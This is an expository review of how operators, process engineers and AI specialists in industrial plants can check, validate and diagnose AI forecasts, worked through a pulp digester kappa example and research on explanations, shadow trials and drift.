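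The researchers then rewrote the explanations. In one example, with figures altered for confidentiality, the system recommends reducing the pressure by 3 bar. Accepting a slightly coarser product accounts for a reduction of about 3.5 bar, and coarser ore adds back about 0.5 bar. The explanation still comes from importance scores, but each effect now has a direction and a unit, so an operator can compare it with experience. Pereira and colleagues criticise industrial explanations for lacking this rewriting step. Their example is a monitor that identifies heart rate and chest movement as the main signs of a worker's fatigue but gives no instruction that anyone could act on.

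*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar preference in manufacturing, where participants wanted a short summary followed by optional detail. Workers' ratings of the explanations varied more than developers', and unexplained technical terms confused some workers.

Whether explanations improve decisions is harder to establish. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) gave three experienced press-line operators at a car manufacturer two versions of a warning system in a simulated control panel. One showed only warnings and error codes, while the other added causes, an indication of confidence and recommended actions. Apak reports that the operators worked harder to interpret the bare warnings and that their trust in that version fluctuated more. However, Apak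 measured speed, accuracy, workload and trust but gives no figures for any of them. The operators also saw the same faults in both versions, so they may have recognised them the second time. Because the fuller version added three things, it's unclear which of them helped. A recommended action, for example, could speed up a decision without making the fault easier to understand.

### When an explanation agrees with the operator

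Zhang and colleagues argue that operators may trust a model more if its explanations feature the variables they consider important. Their only example is an operator who made a different claim, that trust would increase if the dashboard allowed comparison between variables. They also give advice that is risky for oversight, writing that explanations featuring the operators' preferred variables give them a basis for judging predictions, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations".

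Suppose the digester model based its forecast of 34 almost entirely on the last few kappa readings, but the display highlights cooking temperature and alkali because operators care about those. The temperature did dip at three in the morning, so the forecast seems reasonable and the operator accepts it. But the model would have forecast 34 without the dip, so confirming the dip doesn't help the operator judge whether the forecast is sound.

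Research outside process plants suggests that explanations can lead people to trust AI too much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that explanations in the form of rules or examples often made people rely more on AI predictions, including incorrect ones. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings gave an average trust rating of 7.3 to an AI without explanations and 8.8 to one with them. The second rating was higher than the 8.4 they gave for confidence in their own scoring, and the study treats this as a strong sign of misplaced trust. The higher rating could be justified if the AI was better than the specialists. However, one specialist described the explanations as "the confirmation for me", and an explanation is poor confirmation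 of a prediction if the same model produced both.

Zhang and colleagues are right that operators need to see their usual variables, so that they can make their own estimate, as nine operators did in the hidden-forecast test. But the display shouldn't present those variables as the model's reasons when they aren't. One solution is to show the plant data in one part of the screen and the model's actual inputs in another, including any that look strange. Labels alone may not be enough, because operators often don't distinguish between a model and its explanation, according to the EXPLAIN guidebook.

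### The forecast of 34 with better information

The table lists what these findings suggest an operator needs and applies it to the digester after the change of wood chips. The entries are illustrative, and no study has tested the list as a whole.

| What the operator needs | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| The main point in one line | Kappa 34 forecast in four hours, target zone 27 to 32 |
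| What the model can do | Forecasts only; it does not change the temperature |
| How accurate it has been lately | Usually within 3 points, but on average 2 points too high since the new chips arrived |
| The usual sensors in one graph | Eight hours of temperature, alkali and measured kappa, with a mark on any sensor the model doesn't use |
| Similar past situations | The last two changes of chip supply, what operators did and how the pulp turned out |
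| What the model can't take into account | No similar chips in the training data; any sensor faults or planned changes tonight |

With this information, the operator can subtract the recent bias and read the forecast as about 32, at the upper edge of the target zone. The usual error of three points gives a range of roughly 29 to 35. The number alone is therefore a weak reason to add heat, so the operator checks the graph. If temperature and alkali have been steady and the pulp came out fine after earlier chip changes, it makes sense to leave the setting alone and watch the next measurement. If the graph shows that the cooking temperature dipped at three o'clock and hasn't fully recovered, there is a physical reason to expect undercooked pulp. The operator can then correct the temperature for the chips still on their way down, although some of the affected pulp is already past the point where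 extra heat would help.

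## What do domain experts need in order to validate a model?

Before an operator can treat a forecast as "usually within 3 points", someone has to establish that figure and find out which kinds of wood it holds for. Domain experts do the part that depends on knowing the process. They need to run the model on inputs they choose, see the plant records that explain odd data, and compare the model with the existing procedure before anyone acts on its output. Importance scores can help them decide where to look, but they usually need a trial in the plant to find out whether a relationship is real.

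### What four engineers at a chip maker asked for

Chip makers build their products on thin silicon discs called wafers, which they measure between steps to check, for example, the thickness of a new film. In this industry, a soft sensor that estimates such values is called virtual metrology. Mević and Krivić, in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (2026), interviewed four engineers at the semiconductor manufacturer Infineon for about 15 minutes each, asking what they would need from such a system before trusting it. Two of the engineers keep a production step running from day to day. The other two develop new processes and recipes, which are the machine settings for a step.

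| | Engineers who keep production running | Engineers who develop processes |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What is wrong now, and where should I look? | How does the model reason, how sure is it, and does it work in unusual cases? |
| Information they wanted | Which inputs the model uses, whether these are within limits, and whether the model takes account of maintenance, recipe changes and new products | The basics of the algorithm, a confidence score, whether enough data supports the prediction, and what happens if a parameter changes |
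| Period of interest | One run compared with the next | Several years of performance |
| Grounds for trust | Scheduled validation runs, alerts at safety limits, and notices that the model needs checking again | A long trial beside the existing procedure, under varied conditions |

Both groups wanted management to settle who is accountable before the company starts using a model. None of the four asked for importance scores, although these are standard in virtual metrology. Mević and Krivić conclude that current explanation methods don't match what engineers need.

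The interviews are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. Of the 15 questions, seven concerned the engineer's background and only two concerned explanations. The engineers hardly used AI in their daily work, and people are unlikely to ask for a kind of score they have never seen. With only two people in each role, the differences between the roles could also be personal, since the four ranged in education from a high school diploma to doctorates and had been at the company for 1.5 to 25 years. All four worked for one company, where Mević also works, and one person conducted all the interviews. Mević and Krivić call their findings exploratory.

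The split between the roles is still believable because it follows from the work each one does. An engineer with a stopped machine needs to find the fault, while an engineer deciding whether to adopt a model has time to ask what it would predict under other settings.

### Checks that depend on knowing the process

Mass balances are the simplest check on whether a model's output is physically possible, because material that enters a vessel has to leave it or stay inside. *Effect of Kappa Number Variation on Modified Pulping of Eucalyptus* (Segura, dos Santos and colleagues, 2016) reports laboratory cooks that produced 55 to 56 kilograms of pulp from every 100 kilograms of dry wood, with most of the rest dissolving into the liquor. If a model estimates 65 kilograms for the same wood and a similar cook, the liquor should contain roughly 10 kilograms less dissolved wood. If the liquor readings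 haven't changed, the model or a sensor is wrong. An energy balance works the same way for heat. A forecast that a vessel will warm up while its steam supply falls is plausible only if there is another source of heat.

Experts should run these checks on the training data as well. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking that the balances close and looking for miscalibrated sensors before building a model. It also warns that labels in plant databases can mislead. A signal that looks like a raw measurement may be a calculated value that someone has filtered or clipped. In pulp mills, the position of a valve can indicate which liquid is in use, but a data scientist could easily mistake that valve for an ordinary flow control.

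Experts also know which conditions a plant will eventually meet, and can test the model under them. This matters because continuous plants are run as steadily as possible, so ten years of records may contain very little data from any other state. Siang and colleagues point out that a soft sensor that doesn't account for the physics becomes unreliable under conditions missing from its data.

Building mass balance equations into a model can help it stay accurate outside the range of its training data. Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, describe a test on 81 antibody production runs, in which researchers trained models on runs with a low product concentration and tested them on runs with a high one. The error of purely data-driven models grew by 50 to 80%, while that of a model combining a neural network with mass balance equations grew by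 only 5 to 10%. The test covers a single process, and an incorrect equation would presumably cause errors of its own, but the result is a good reason to ask how a model performs beyond its usual range.

Maintenance and product changes need a separate check because a model can fail after them even when every reading is in its normal range. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that soft sensors pass validation and then drift away from the real process after maintenance, a new feedstock or a change in the plant's automatic control. They add that getting new laboratory data and retraining can take hours or days. An expert can take the dates of past sensor replacements and wood changes from the maintenance and shift records and compare the model's errors before and after each one. If the errors jump every time, the plant needs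 a rule for what operators do with the forecasts until someone has corrected the model.

### A model that gets the digester backwards

Pulp makers combine time and temperature in the H-factor because a short, hot cook can remove as much lignin as a long, cooler one. Segura, Vivian and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of the H-factor for Controlling Eucalyptus Kraft Pulping*, give the formula as

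H = ∫ exp(43.19 − 16113/T) dt

where T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the time in hours. An hour at 100 °C adds about 1 to the H-factor and an hour at 171 °C adds about 1,000. The researchers cooked eucalyptus chips at eight combinations of time and temperature, from 28 minutes at 175 °C to just over 12 hours at 140 °C, all with an H-factor of 825. The kappa numbers came out between 22.1 and 23.7, with no statistically significant difference.

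More cooking should lower kappa. In Luo, Liu and colleagues (2001), in *Kinetics-Based Model for Predicting Kappa Number During Batch Kraft Cooking*, the relationship is

kappa = A − B ln[(H − H₀) E^R]

Here H₀ and E are the H-factor and the alkali concentration at the start of the main phase of lignin removal, and A, B and R are constants fitted to data. Each additional 100 points of H-factor lowers kappa by less than the previous 100 did because of the logarithm.

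To test the digester model, a process engineer can take the inputs behind the forecast of 34 and change only the cooking. If the H-factor was 1,000, the engineer can raise it to 1,100, change the temperature input to match, leave the wood and alkali inputs the same, and run the model again. The forecast should fall, for example to 32. If it rises to 36, the model is predicting that more cooking leaves more lignin in the pulp, and someone has to find out why before the mill relies on it. The engineer can also change time and temperature together so that the H-factor stays the same, in which case the forecast should barely move.

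The expected size of the effect is harder to determine. In the 2016 eucalyptus cooks, the H-factor rose from 680 to 805 and kappa fell from 17.7 to 14.9, but the researchers also raised the alkali from 17.5% to 19.0%. An engineer who attributed the whole 2.8-point drop to the H-factor would overestimate its effect and might reject a sound model for predicting a smaller drop.

A model can learn a reversed effect even when the code has no mistakes. Suppose the mill receives two kinds of chips. Operators cook the easy kind to an H-factor of 900 and get a kappa of 29. They cook the hard kind to 1,100, which isn't quite enough, and get 31. A model with no data on chip type will learn that more cooking goes with a higher kappa. Its forecasts may be accurate as long as operators keep treating the two kinds this way. But if the mill uses the model to recommend settings, the model will recommend less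 cooking for pulp that is already undercooked.

The effect could also be reversed because the data pair each H-factor with the wrong pulp, an easy mistake given the digester's long delay. A process engineer will probably think of the hard chips first, while an AI specialist will probably think of the timestamps, so it helps if they look at the result together.

### Shadow running, step by step

One of the Infineon engineers would begin by running the AI in parallel with the existing procedures and comparing the results. In such a shadow run, the model receives live data and makes predictions, but nobody acts on them. Unlike a test on old records, a shadow run also tests the live sensors and data connections the model will depend on.

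The most detailed rules for such acceptance tests come from medicine factories. In PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft guideline for AI in drug manufacturing, a process expert is responsible for describing the model's job, including common and rare variations in its inputs, and for setting the pass criteria before testing starts. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory has to know how well that process performs. A pulp mill doesn't have to follow this guideline, but it could use the same approach:

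1. The process engineer writes down what the model is for, which conditions it must handle and what counts as a pass. For example, the average error must be no larger than the operators' own, and the bias must stay below one point for every type of wood.
2. Operators run the digester as before, without seeing the forecasts. Every four hours the system stores a forecast, and the operator notes their own estimate of the kappa number four hours ahead.
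3. When the measurement arrives, an AI specialist matches it to both predictions and records the two errors.
4. The specialist sorts the errors by type of wood, production rate and any recent maintenance. The engineer looks up the largest misses in the shift log.
5. The engineer reports whether the model met each criterion, and the manager responsible for production decides whether to use it and under which conditions.

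Operators will correct the process when, say, the temperature dips, even if they haven't seen the forecasts, and this makes it hard to tell whether the forecast was right. The engineer therefore has to score these cases separately. Discarding them would be a mistake, because they include most of the times when a forecast would have been useful.

The measurements aren't perfect either. The Infineon engineers said repeated measurements of the same equipment can differ, and that it often takes several tests before the results meet the specification. If a plant keeps only the last result, its records will make the product look better than it is, and an accurate model will appear wrong.

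The length of the trial should depend on what happens during it. For the digester, the trial would need to include each regular type of chips, at least one change between them, high and low production rates, a sensor replacement and a restart after a shutdown. A trial that ends in September provides little evidence of how the model will handle frozen chips in January. If one of these conditions doesn't occur, the manager can extend the trial or approve the model only for the conditions in which it was tested.

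The people who built the model shouldn't decide alone that it has passed. PIC/S says developers should have no access to the test data. In organisations too small for that, they should work in pairs with a colleague who hasn't seen it. After a model passes, AI specialists still have to monitor its errors, and a changed model may need a new trial.

### Why a quiet three months proves little

Suppose a serious upset, such as a blocked screen that disturbs the whole digester, happens at random twice a year on average. The expected number in a three-month trial is 0.5, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The mill would need to run the trial for about 18 months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

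One upset isn't much of a test either. To be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than one upset in ten, the mill would have to see it handle 29 in a row without failing, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 5%. At two upsets a year, that takes fourteen and a half years.

An overall accuracy figure hides failures during upsets. The model makes 540 forecasts in 90 days. If the digester has one upset in that time and it causes the only two wrong forecasts, the model's accuracy is still 99.6%.

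The shortage of failure data also affects training. *Analysing Big Data in Dairy Processing, By Throwing Most of It Away* reports that early models of a dairy process predicted poorly, partly because failures were so rare that there was too little data on them. If a model has been trained on few upsets and tested on none, its behaviour during an upset is unknown.

Experts can shorten the wait by replaying past upsets that the AI specialists kept out of the training data. They can also simulate upsets, although the results are only as reliable as the simulation. For conditions that remain untested, it is safer to hide the forecast when readings leave the range covered by the trial, and to tell operators why it is hidden.

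### A field experiment in a chip factory

Experts can also use a model's explanations to decide what to change in the plant. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes the best-known test of this, at a Hitachi ABB factory in Switzerland that makes chips for power equipment. Production took 200 steps, and some finished chips failed the final electrical test for reasons that were hard to trace.

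The researchers had records of 1,197 batches, each with 3,614 measurements, and trained a model to predict the yield, the share of chips that pass. They then calculated SHAP values, which split a prediction into one contribution for each input. If the average yield is 82 and the model predicts 70 for a batch, that batch's contributions add up to −12. A measurement's importance is the average size of its contributions over all batches, ignoring sign. A step's importance is the sum of the importances of its measurements.

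Two steps ranked highest, one that implants impurities into the silicon and one that etches its surface. The measurements couldn't be adjusted, but process engineers suggested that they might depend on which machine performed the step. The researchers compared the contributions by machine and found one good machine for each step.

Hitachi ABB then took 24 wafers from a new batch, divided them into four groups of six and treated them identically except at these two steps. The company rescaled the yields to a range of 0 to 100 to keep its real figures secret.

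| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 38.2 |
| Good | Poor | 50.6 |
| Poor | Good | 85.7 |
| Good | Good | 86.0 |

Compared with the factory's past average, the group with both good machines lost 21.7% less yield. The company later applied the method to another product and changed two etching steps, after which yield losses fell by 51.3%. It had not identified those steps with its usual tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge. The 51.3% figure compares February to June 2020 with July and August, without a control group, so something else may have contributed.

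The importance scores were a poor guide to the size of the gain. Implantation scored 4.18 and etching 2.30, yet nearly all the improvement in the experiment came from etching. Senoner and colleagues explain that the poorly performing implantation machines had handled more of the past batches, which raised that step's score. Such scores may be sensible for setting priorities for a year's production, but an engineer can't use them to predict how much a particular batch will gain.

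Later researchers have questioned how well the method suits chip making. *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025), from IBM, criticises most studies in the field for applying Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, without examining their assumptions, and points out that Shapley values ignore the order of the steps. If an early step damages a wafer and a later measurement picks up the damage, the score may go to the measurement instead of the step. In *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues developed a version that takes the order into account and used it to trace defects at a research factory in Albany, New York.

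### Could correlations have misled the engineers?

Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that their method works from correlations, so it could have identified the wrong machines. If the factory had sent its most difficult batches to one etching machine, that machine would have looked bad whatever its condition. A second type of model selected the same machines, but both models learned from the same records and would have shared the error.

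Different models don't always agree on which variables matter. When BASF (2018) used four statistical methods to find the variables behind a plant's yield, all four ranked the same variable first but disagreed about the rest of the top five. The team then asked managers, operators and technology experts for a shortlist.

Asking experts helps, but they can also explain a false lead convincingly. At Hitachi ABB, experts explained after seeing the results that the poor implantation machines shed particles and that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched the wafers in four places. The scratch explanation is better than most because anyone can check a wafer for scratches. But the experiment ruled out difficult batches as the cause, because all 24 wafers came from the same batch and went through the same machines at every other step.

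The study didn't include engineers who chose improvements without the scores, so it can't show how much the explanations added to their judgement. The method also can't find a cause that never varied. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature, so its records contain no better one to learn from.

A mill can't divide the contents of its digester into four groups, but it can make small, planned changes to the cooking temperature and measure the kappa number when that pulp comes out. The engineers set the order of the changes in advance so that it doesn't follow the type of wood. Some of the pulp will be slightly off target, but the engineers get data in which hard chips don't always get more cooking, so they can check whether the model predicts the effect of cooking in the right direction.

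## What do AI specialists need in order to find and repair a faulty model?

When a model's errors grow, an AI specialist has to find the cause before repairing anything. The fault may lie in a sensor, the software that carries the readings, the training data, the model or the method that explains it. All of these may also be working, and the plant may have changed. Retraining, the obvious remedy, fixes only some of these problems and can make others worse. In *MLOps* (Faubel and Schmid, 2024), a product owner at a maker of industrial control systems says that as a plant ages and its valves wear, "you never know if it's really a problem of the model itself". The model's errors alone are rarely enough to identify the cause, so specialists also need second measurements, a history of what happened in the plant and stored copies of the model's inputs.

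### Is anything wrong at all?

Suppose the digester model gives a range with each forecast that should contain the measured kappa number 90% of the time. Out of 200 forecasts, a little over a month's worth, about 20 should miss, but 46 do. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation of their number is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. The count is then about six standard deviations above the expected 20, which would almost never happen by chance.

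But successive forecasts aren't independent. One delivery of unusual chips can feed the digester for a day, and a dirty sensor stays dirty until someone cleans it. If each such problem causes six misses in a row, the 46 misses come from about eight events, which is much weaker evidence than 46 independent misses. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) found similar clusters in weather forecasts, where 90% ranges missed far more often on the day after a miss.

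The specialist can allow for this. Suppose that in earlier months, when the model worked well, it missed 5% of the time after a hit and 55% of the time after a miss. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the correlation between successive outcomes is 0.5, which multiplies the variance by roughly (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or three. The standard deviation rises to 7.3 and the excess shrinks to 3.5 standard deviations. If the specialist set the width of the ranges from only 200 earlier outcomes, that width is also uncertain, which doubles the variance and reduces the excess to 2.5 standard deviations. The alarm still deserves an investigation, but it is no longer close to proof of a fault.

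Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, estimate this uncertainty from blocks of consecutive earlier data, which keep clusters of misses together. In two of their simulations, tests that ignored this clustering raised false alarms 16% and 32% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They also tested a year of hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New England, where 90% ranges contained 91.2% of the outcomes. The usual test found this significantly different from 90%, but under their test anything from 84% to 93% was within normal variation. The blocks should come from a period when the model was working properly, because a real fault also makes misses cluster, and a specialist who used the bad month to define normal variation could hide the fault.

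Plants can also check the inputs for drift without waiting for a kappa measurement, but some common drift detectors are nearly useless on small samples. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five of them on 30 simulated days without drift. The population stability index, which is popular in industry, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when it had 50 records a day, and on fewer than two days when it had 200. Another detector gave hardly any false alarms but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced in other tests. Singh used census records drawn at random. A plant sensor can supply thousands of readings a day, but each is almost a copy of the one before, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent records.

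### Where the fault could be

Suppose the misses are real and most of the forecasts were too high. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that drift tests can show that data have changed but often reveal little about the cause. It makes sense to check the measurements first, because an error there distorts every later check.

A faulty sensor can make a good model look bad. If the kappa meter at the outlet reads two points low, correct forecasts will appear two points too high. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves that the meter's readings alone can't reveal this error. A reading is the true value plus the sensor's error plus noise, so a slow drift in the sensor and an equally slow change in the process produce the same numbers. In simulations of a tank and a heated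 vessel, Klymenko's software attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the sensor. With a second signal that measured how fast the process itself was changing, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly.

At the mill, the second source could be a laboratory test of the same pulp. If the test result matches the meter reading, the forecasts are too high. If it doesn't, the meter needs recalibrating and the model may not need changing. Retraining the model then would teach it the meter's error, and the forecasts would go wrong again as soon as a technician fixed the meter.

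Faults in the data pipeline, the software between the sensors and the model, often leave clearer traces. Values go missing, arrive as zeros or repeat an earlier stretch exactly, which a noisy sensor's readings would almost never do. In the simulations, Klymenko correctly attributed at least 99% of the detected pipeline faults. But when Klymenko inserted faults into real recordings from a water-circulation rig, the detection software found only 64% of the repeated stretches, largely because two of the eight sensors gave rounded values, which repeat even without a fault. It also raised 3.6 false alarms an hour. A wrong time zone is harder to spot because every value looks normal but belongs to different pulp. The specialist can check for this by tracing a few forecasts by hand from the raw readings.

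Faults in the training data, such as mislabelled readings or too few examples of one kind of wood, usually date from before the model went live. The errors they cause are concentrated in certain conditions rather than starting on a certain date. Good validation scores don't rule out such faults. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) found that standard cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest, overestimates performance when sensors drift. One likely reason is that the training and test records come from the same weeks. Training on data up to June and testing on data from July onwards, for example, gives a more realistic estimate.

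If the data are sound and include plenty of similar pulp, the most likely cause of the errors is the model itself. It may be too simple to capture the effect of alkali, or so flexible that it fits noise in the data. The specialist can train a different type of model on the same data. If the new model predicts clearly better on new pulp, the old model was at least part of the problem.

Sometimes an operator reports a fault when the forecast is right and only the explanation is wrong. Suppose the display lists alkali as the main reason for a forecast, but the forecast barely moves when the specialist changes the alkali value in a copy of the inputs. The explanation then misrepresents the model, and retraining would waste time. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends that plants monitor explanation methods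 as well as models. The checks include how closely an explanation matches the model and how stable it is when the inputs change slightly.

The remaining possibility is a change in the plant. Faubel and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship the model learned changes, for instance because a heat exchanger has fouled. The type of drift in the digester depends on which variables the model uses as inputs. If the new chips cook more easily and wood type is an input, the specialist will see data drift. If wood type isn't an input, the specialist will see concept drift. Temperature and alkali will look normal while kappa keeps coming out lower than forecast, so a detector that monitors only the inputs will miss the change.

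The shift log is probably the best evidence here, because it records the day the new chips arrived. Zong and colleagues have tried to automate this step by using a language model to classify the likely cause of the error from shift logs and maintenance records. The cause might be a sensor offset, a different feed or a process that now responds more slowly. A separate calculation combines this classification with measurements and applies a limited correction to the forecast, or none if the evidence is unclear. The method depends on someone having written the log, but on a mineral thickening process and a public penicillin dataset it cut the average error by more than 20% under major changes.

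A lasting change calls for new training data, but a temporary one may not. Faubel and Schmid warn against automatic retraining when an operator has physically altered the plant. If the operator bypassed a heater for two days, a model retrained on data from those days would be wrong once the heater was back. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes keeping an idle model alongside the live one so that specialists can validate an update before it takes over.

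### What data scientists at Siemens asked for

Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025), in *How to explain it to data scientists?*, interviewed 12 data scientists at Siemens about a system, not yet built, that would detect when a model was performing badly, rank the likely causes and recommend a remedy. All 12 had at least three years of industrial experience with machine learning, but only seven had maintained a model. In 2024, the researchers showed them diagrams of the information such a system could provide and asked what was missing. In January 2025, they showed the same 12 people revised diagrams and asked which parts would help with which purpose, such as comparing remedies or predicting how well one would work.

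The participants wanted a lot of information from outside machine learning. The revised diagram for maintaining a model includes changes in material, lighting and conveyor speed, as well as hardware replacements, software updates and the usual measures of accuracy and drift. One participant suggested grouping symptoms into patterns, such as a score that drops on several machines every Monday from six to nine in the morning. Such a pattern suggests that the cause is something people do on Mondays, which specialists would not find by examining the model alone.

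Another participant wanted the information arranged in a chain from context to symptom, cause and remedy, and Degen and colleagues conclude that explanations for data scientists should be structured as a causal story. Their second round supports this less clearly, since of the 153 selections participants made for model maintenance, 41 went to the ranked list of remedies and only 7 to the causal chain. Participants may have liked the chain as a way to arrange information without needing it as a separate item.

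Eleven of the 12 participants agreed that the revised content would help a data scientist decide with confidence. However, they had helped design it and none of them had to diagnose a real fault, so the result reflects their preferences and doesn't show whether they would find faults faster. One participant said that data scientists aren't experts in the application and should discuss remedies with someone who is.

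*XAIProcessLens* (Manca, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, narrower tool for this group, a dashboard developed largely at ABB that lets specialists examine a model offline. The paper demonstrates it on a model that identifies which of 14 phases, such as reaction or cooling, a chemical batch reactor is in from 20 minutes of readings of five variables. A confusion matrix counts how often the model mistakes one phase for another. The specialist can then see which variables matter most overall and which ones the model uses to tell two particular phases apart, and can generate counterfactuals for a single case.

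If the model confused reaction with cooling and relied mainly on steam flow to distinguish them, for example, the specialist could start by checking the steam sensor. But the published description of the dashboard mentions no maintenance records or shift notes, so the specialist would have to ask whether anyone had worked on that sensor. Manca and colleagues had not yet tested the dashboard with users.

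### Reconstructing an old decision

The dashboard came out of the EXPLAIN project, as did the architecture by Faubel and colleagues for MLOps, the work of deploying and maintaining machine learning models. It has five parts, which manage the data, train models, store and run approved versions, collect feedback from users, and monitor the models and explanations in use. Much of the design concerns record-keeping. To find out why the digester model forecast 34 on a night six months ago, a specialist following it would need:

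- the sensor behind each reading, its settings at the time, and the date and time with the time zone
- a copy of the data that nobody can alter, since the laboratory may have corrected a value the next day
- the steps that cleaned and transformed the readings
- the version of the model, the data used to train it and the versions of the software
- the forecast, linked to the inputs that produced it
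- the explanation method and the explanation it gave

A good way to test these records is to rerun the old model with them. If it doesn't forecast 34, something is missing or wrong. The records should also include what the operator did next, which the design provides for, and what else was on the screen, because the specialist can't reconstruct the decision from the forecast alone.

In 2023, this was still largely a plan. The partners had built only some of the parts, and one implementation, for electronics manufacturing, had no automatic retraining, alerts or data monitoring. The three large companies that Faubel and Schmid interviewed between August 2022 and February 2023 had dedicated teams for this work, but a data scientist at one described its monitoring as "very basic". Practice may have improved since. Newer work by Klymenko and by Zong and colleagues offers better methods of diagnosis,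 but they tested these on simulated or recorded data, so their results don't show how many plants use similar methods.

### Accurate and still unsafe

A hypothetical model recommends how fast to feed an ingredient into a reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Its forecasts of batch time are accurate, its 90% ranges contain 90% of the outcomes and its inputs show no drift. In the plant's records, batches fed faster finished sooner, so in August the model recommends feeding faster. A process engineer knows that all the fast batches ran in winter, when the cooling water was cold. In August, the cooling may not remove the heat quickly enough, and the reaction could run out of control.

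No statistical test on the plant's records would reveal this, because such tests compare predictions with what has happened, and plants avoid running at dangerous settings.

The AI specialist can check whether a recommendation lies outside the training data. A check on one input at a time would miss this case, since the feed rate and the water temperature are within their usual ranges and only the combination is new. A check on combinations would flag it, but the specialist still couldn't tell whether it was harmless or explosive. The engineer therefore has to set the limits, including limits on combinations, and the specialist can then make sure the software never recommends anything beyond them.

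## Which interface designs help each group check a prediction?

People check a prediction mostly by comparing it with something else, so the most useful parts of an interface are those that show a good comparison. A design for forging shows the predicted results of three sets of machine settings side by side. A design for pulp mills finds past situations that were similar to the current one and turned out well. Five operators tried the pulp design and mostly liked it, but no experiment tested the forging design. Neither study measured whether people caught more wrong predictions, and there is little such evidence for other designs either.

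### Three sets of settings side by side

Mendoza and colleagues gave operators, domain experts and AI specialists the same main screen. On the left, the user picks a process step and the pieces of material to process. The software colours the pieces so that similar ones stand out. The top of the screen shows each piece's measurements and the design document for the chosen step.

Three columns at the bottom compare machine settings. The first shows the defaults, the second shows what the AI suggests for these exact pieces, and the third lets users enter their own settings within an allowed range. A table next to the columns lists the target measurements and the results a model predicts for each column. The user then presses "Go" for one of the three.

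In the digester, such a screen might show the default temperature of 160 °C with a predicted kappa number of 34, the AI's suggestion of 164 °C with 30, and the operator's own choice of 162 °C with 32. The operator can see that the cautious option only just reaches the target zone, which a screen with one recommendation and an "accept" button wouldn't show.

The weakness is that all the predicted results come from AI, so if the model is wrong about this wood, it is probably wrong in all three columns. If the software suggests the settings with the best predicted result, the AI's column will look best whether or not the model is right. It would help to add a real result, such as how similar material turned out the last time someone used the default settings.

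Mendoza and colleagues also want the tool to nudge users towards the AI's suggested settings by explaining their predicted results, because they expect these settings to work better. This makes sense as a way to get people to use the tool, but it discourages checking. They recognize that the tool could give users a false sense of security, and say it will need reliable measures of how faithful its explanations are.

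A button opens the explanations on a second screen. The materials, settings and predicted results stay visible at the top. Below them, the user can scroll through how much each measurement and setting contributed to the prediction. Operators get the shortest version. Domain experts get a more precise one that leaves out what they would find obvious, and AI specialists can open as many explanations as they want. The published mock-up did not specify how these contributions would look, and the team had so far connected the interface to synthetic data.

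Keeping explanations behind a button simplifies the main screen, but operators will probably press the button only when a prediction looks odd, and a forecast of 34 doesn't. Any reason to doubt a plausible number, such as a recent bias in the forecasts, therefore belongs on the main screen.

### A decision tree that imitates the model

Mendoza and colleagues plan to generate the explanations by training a decision tree as a surrogate for the AI model. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the cooking temperature is below 158 °C, until it reaches a prediction. The specialists would train the tree on the AI model's predictions instead of real results, so it would learn to imitate the model, including its mistakes.

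In a decision tree, the path to a prediction explains it, and other paths show what the tree would have predicted under different conditions. If the path for pulp cooked below 158 °C leads to a forecast of 34 and the neighbouring path for higher temperatures leads to 31, the display can show that a higher temperature would have changed the forecast to 31.

Specialists can choose the tree's depth. Each question splits the cases in two, so a tree of depth d has at most 2^d end points, which is 8 for depth 3 and 256 for depth 8. Each end point gives one fixed value. Suppose the model's kappa forecasts range from 22 to 38. Even if a tree of depth 3 divides that range evenly, each end point covers 2 points, so the tree's forecast can differ from the model's by up to 1 point. At depth 8, the maximum difference falls to about 0.03 points. Real trees match the model less closely because they divide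 the inputs rather than the forecasts.

Mendoza and colleagues see this as a way to offer either simple, approximate explanations or complex, accurate ones. Operators have the least time and need the shortest explanations, so they would presumably get the shallow tree. They would then have the least accurate account of the model, even though they have to act on its forecast. For example, the model might forecast 34 because the new chips need more alkali than usual. If the shallow tree includes only temperature, production rate and alkali, it would leave out the chips, and the operator might accept the forecast for the wrong reason.

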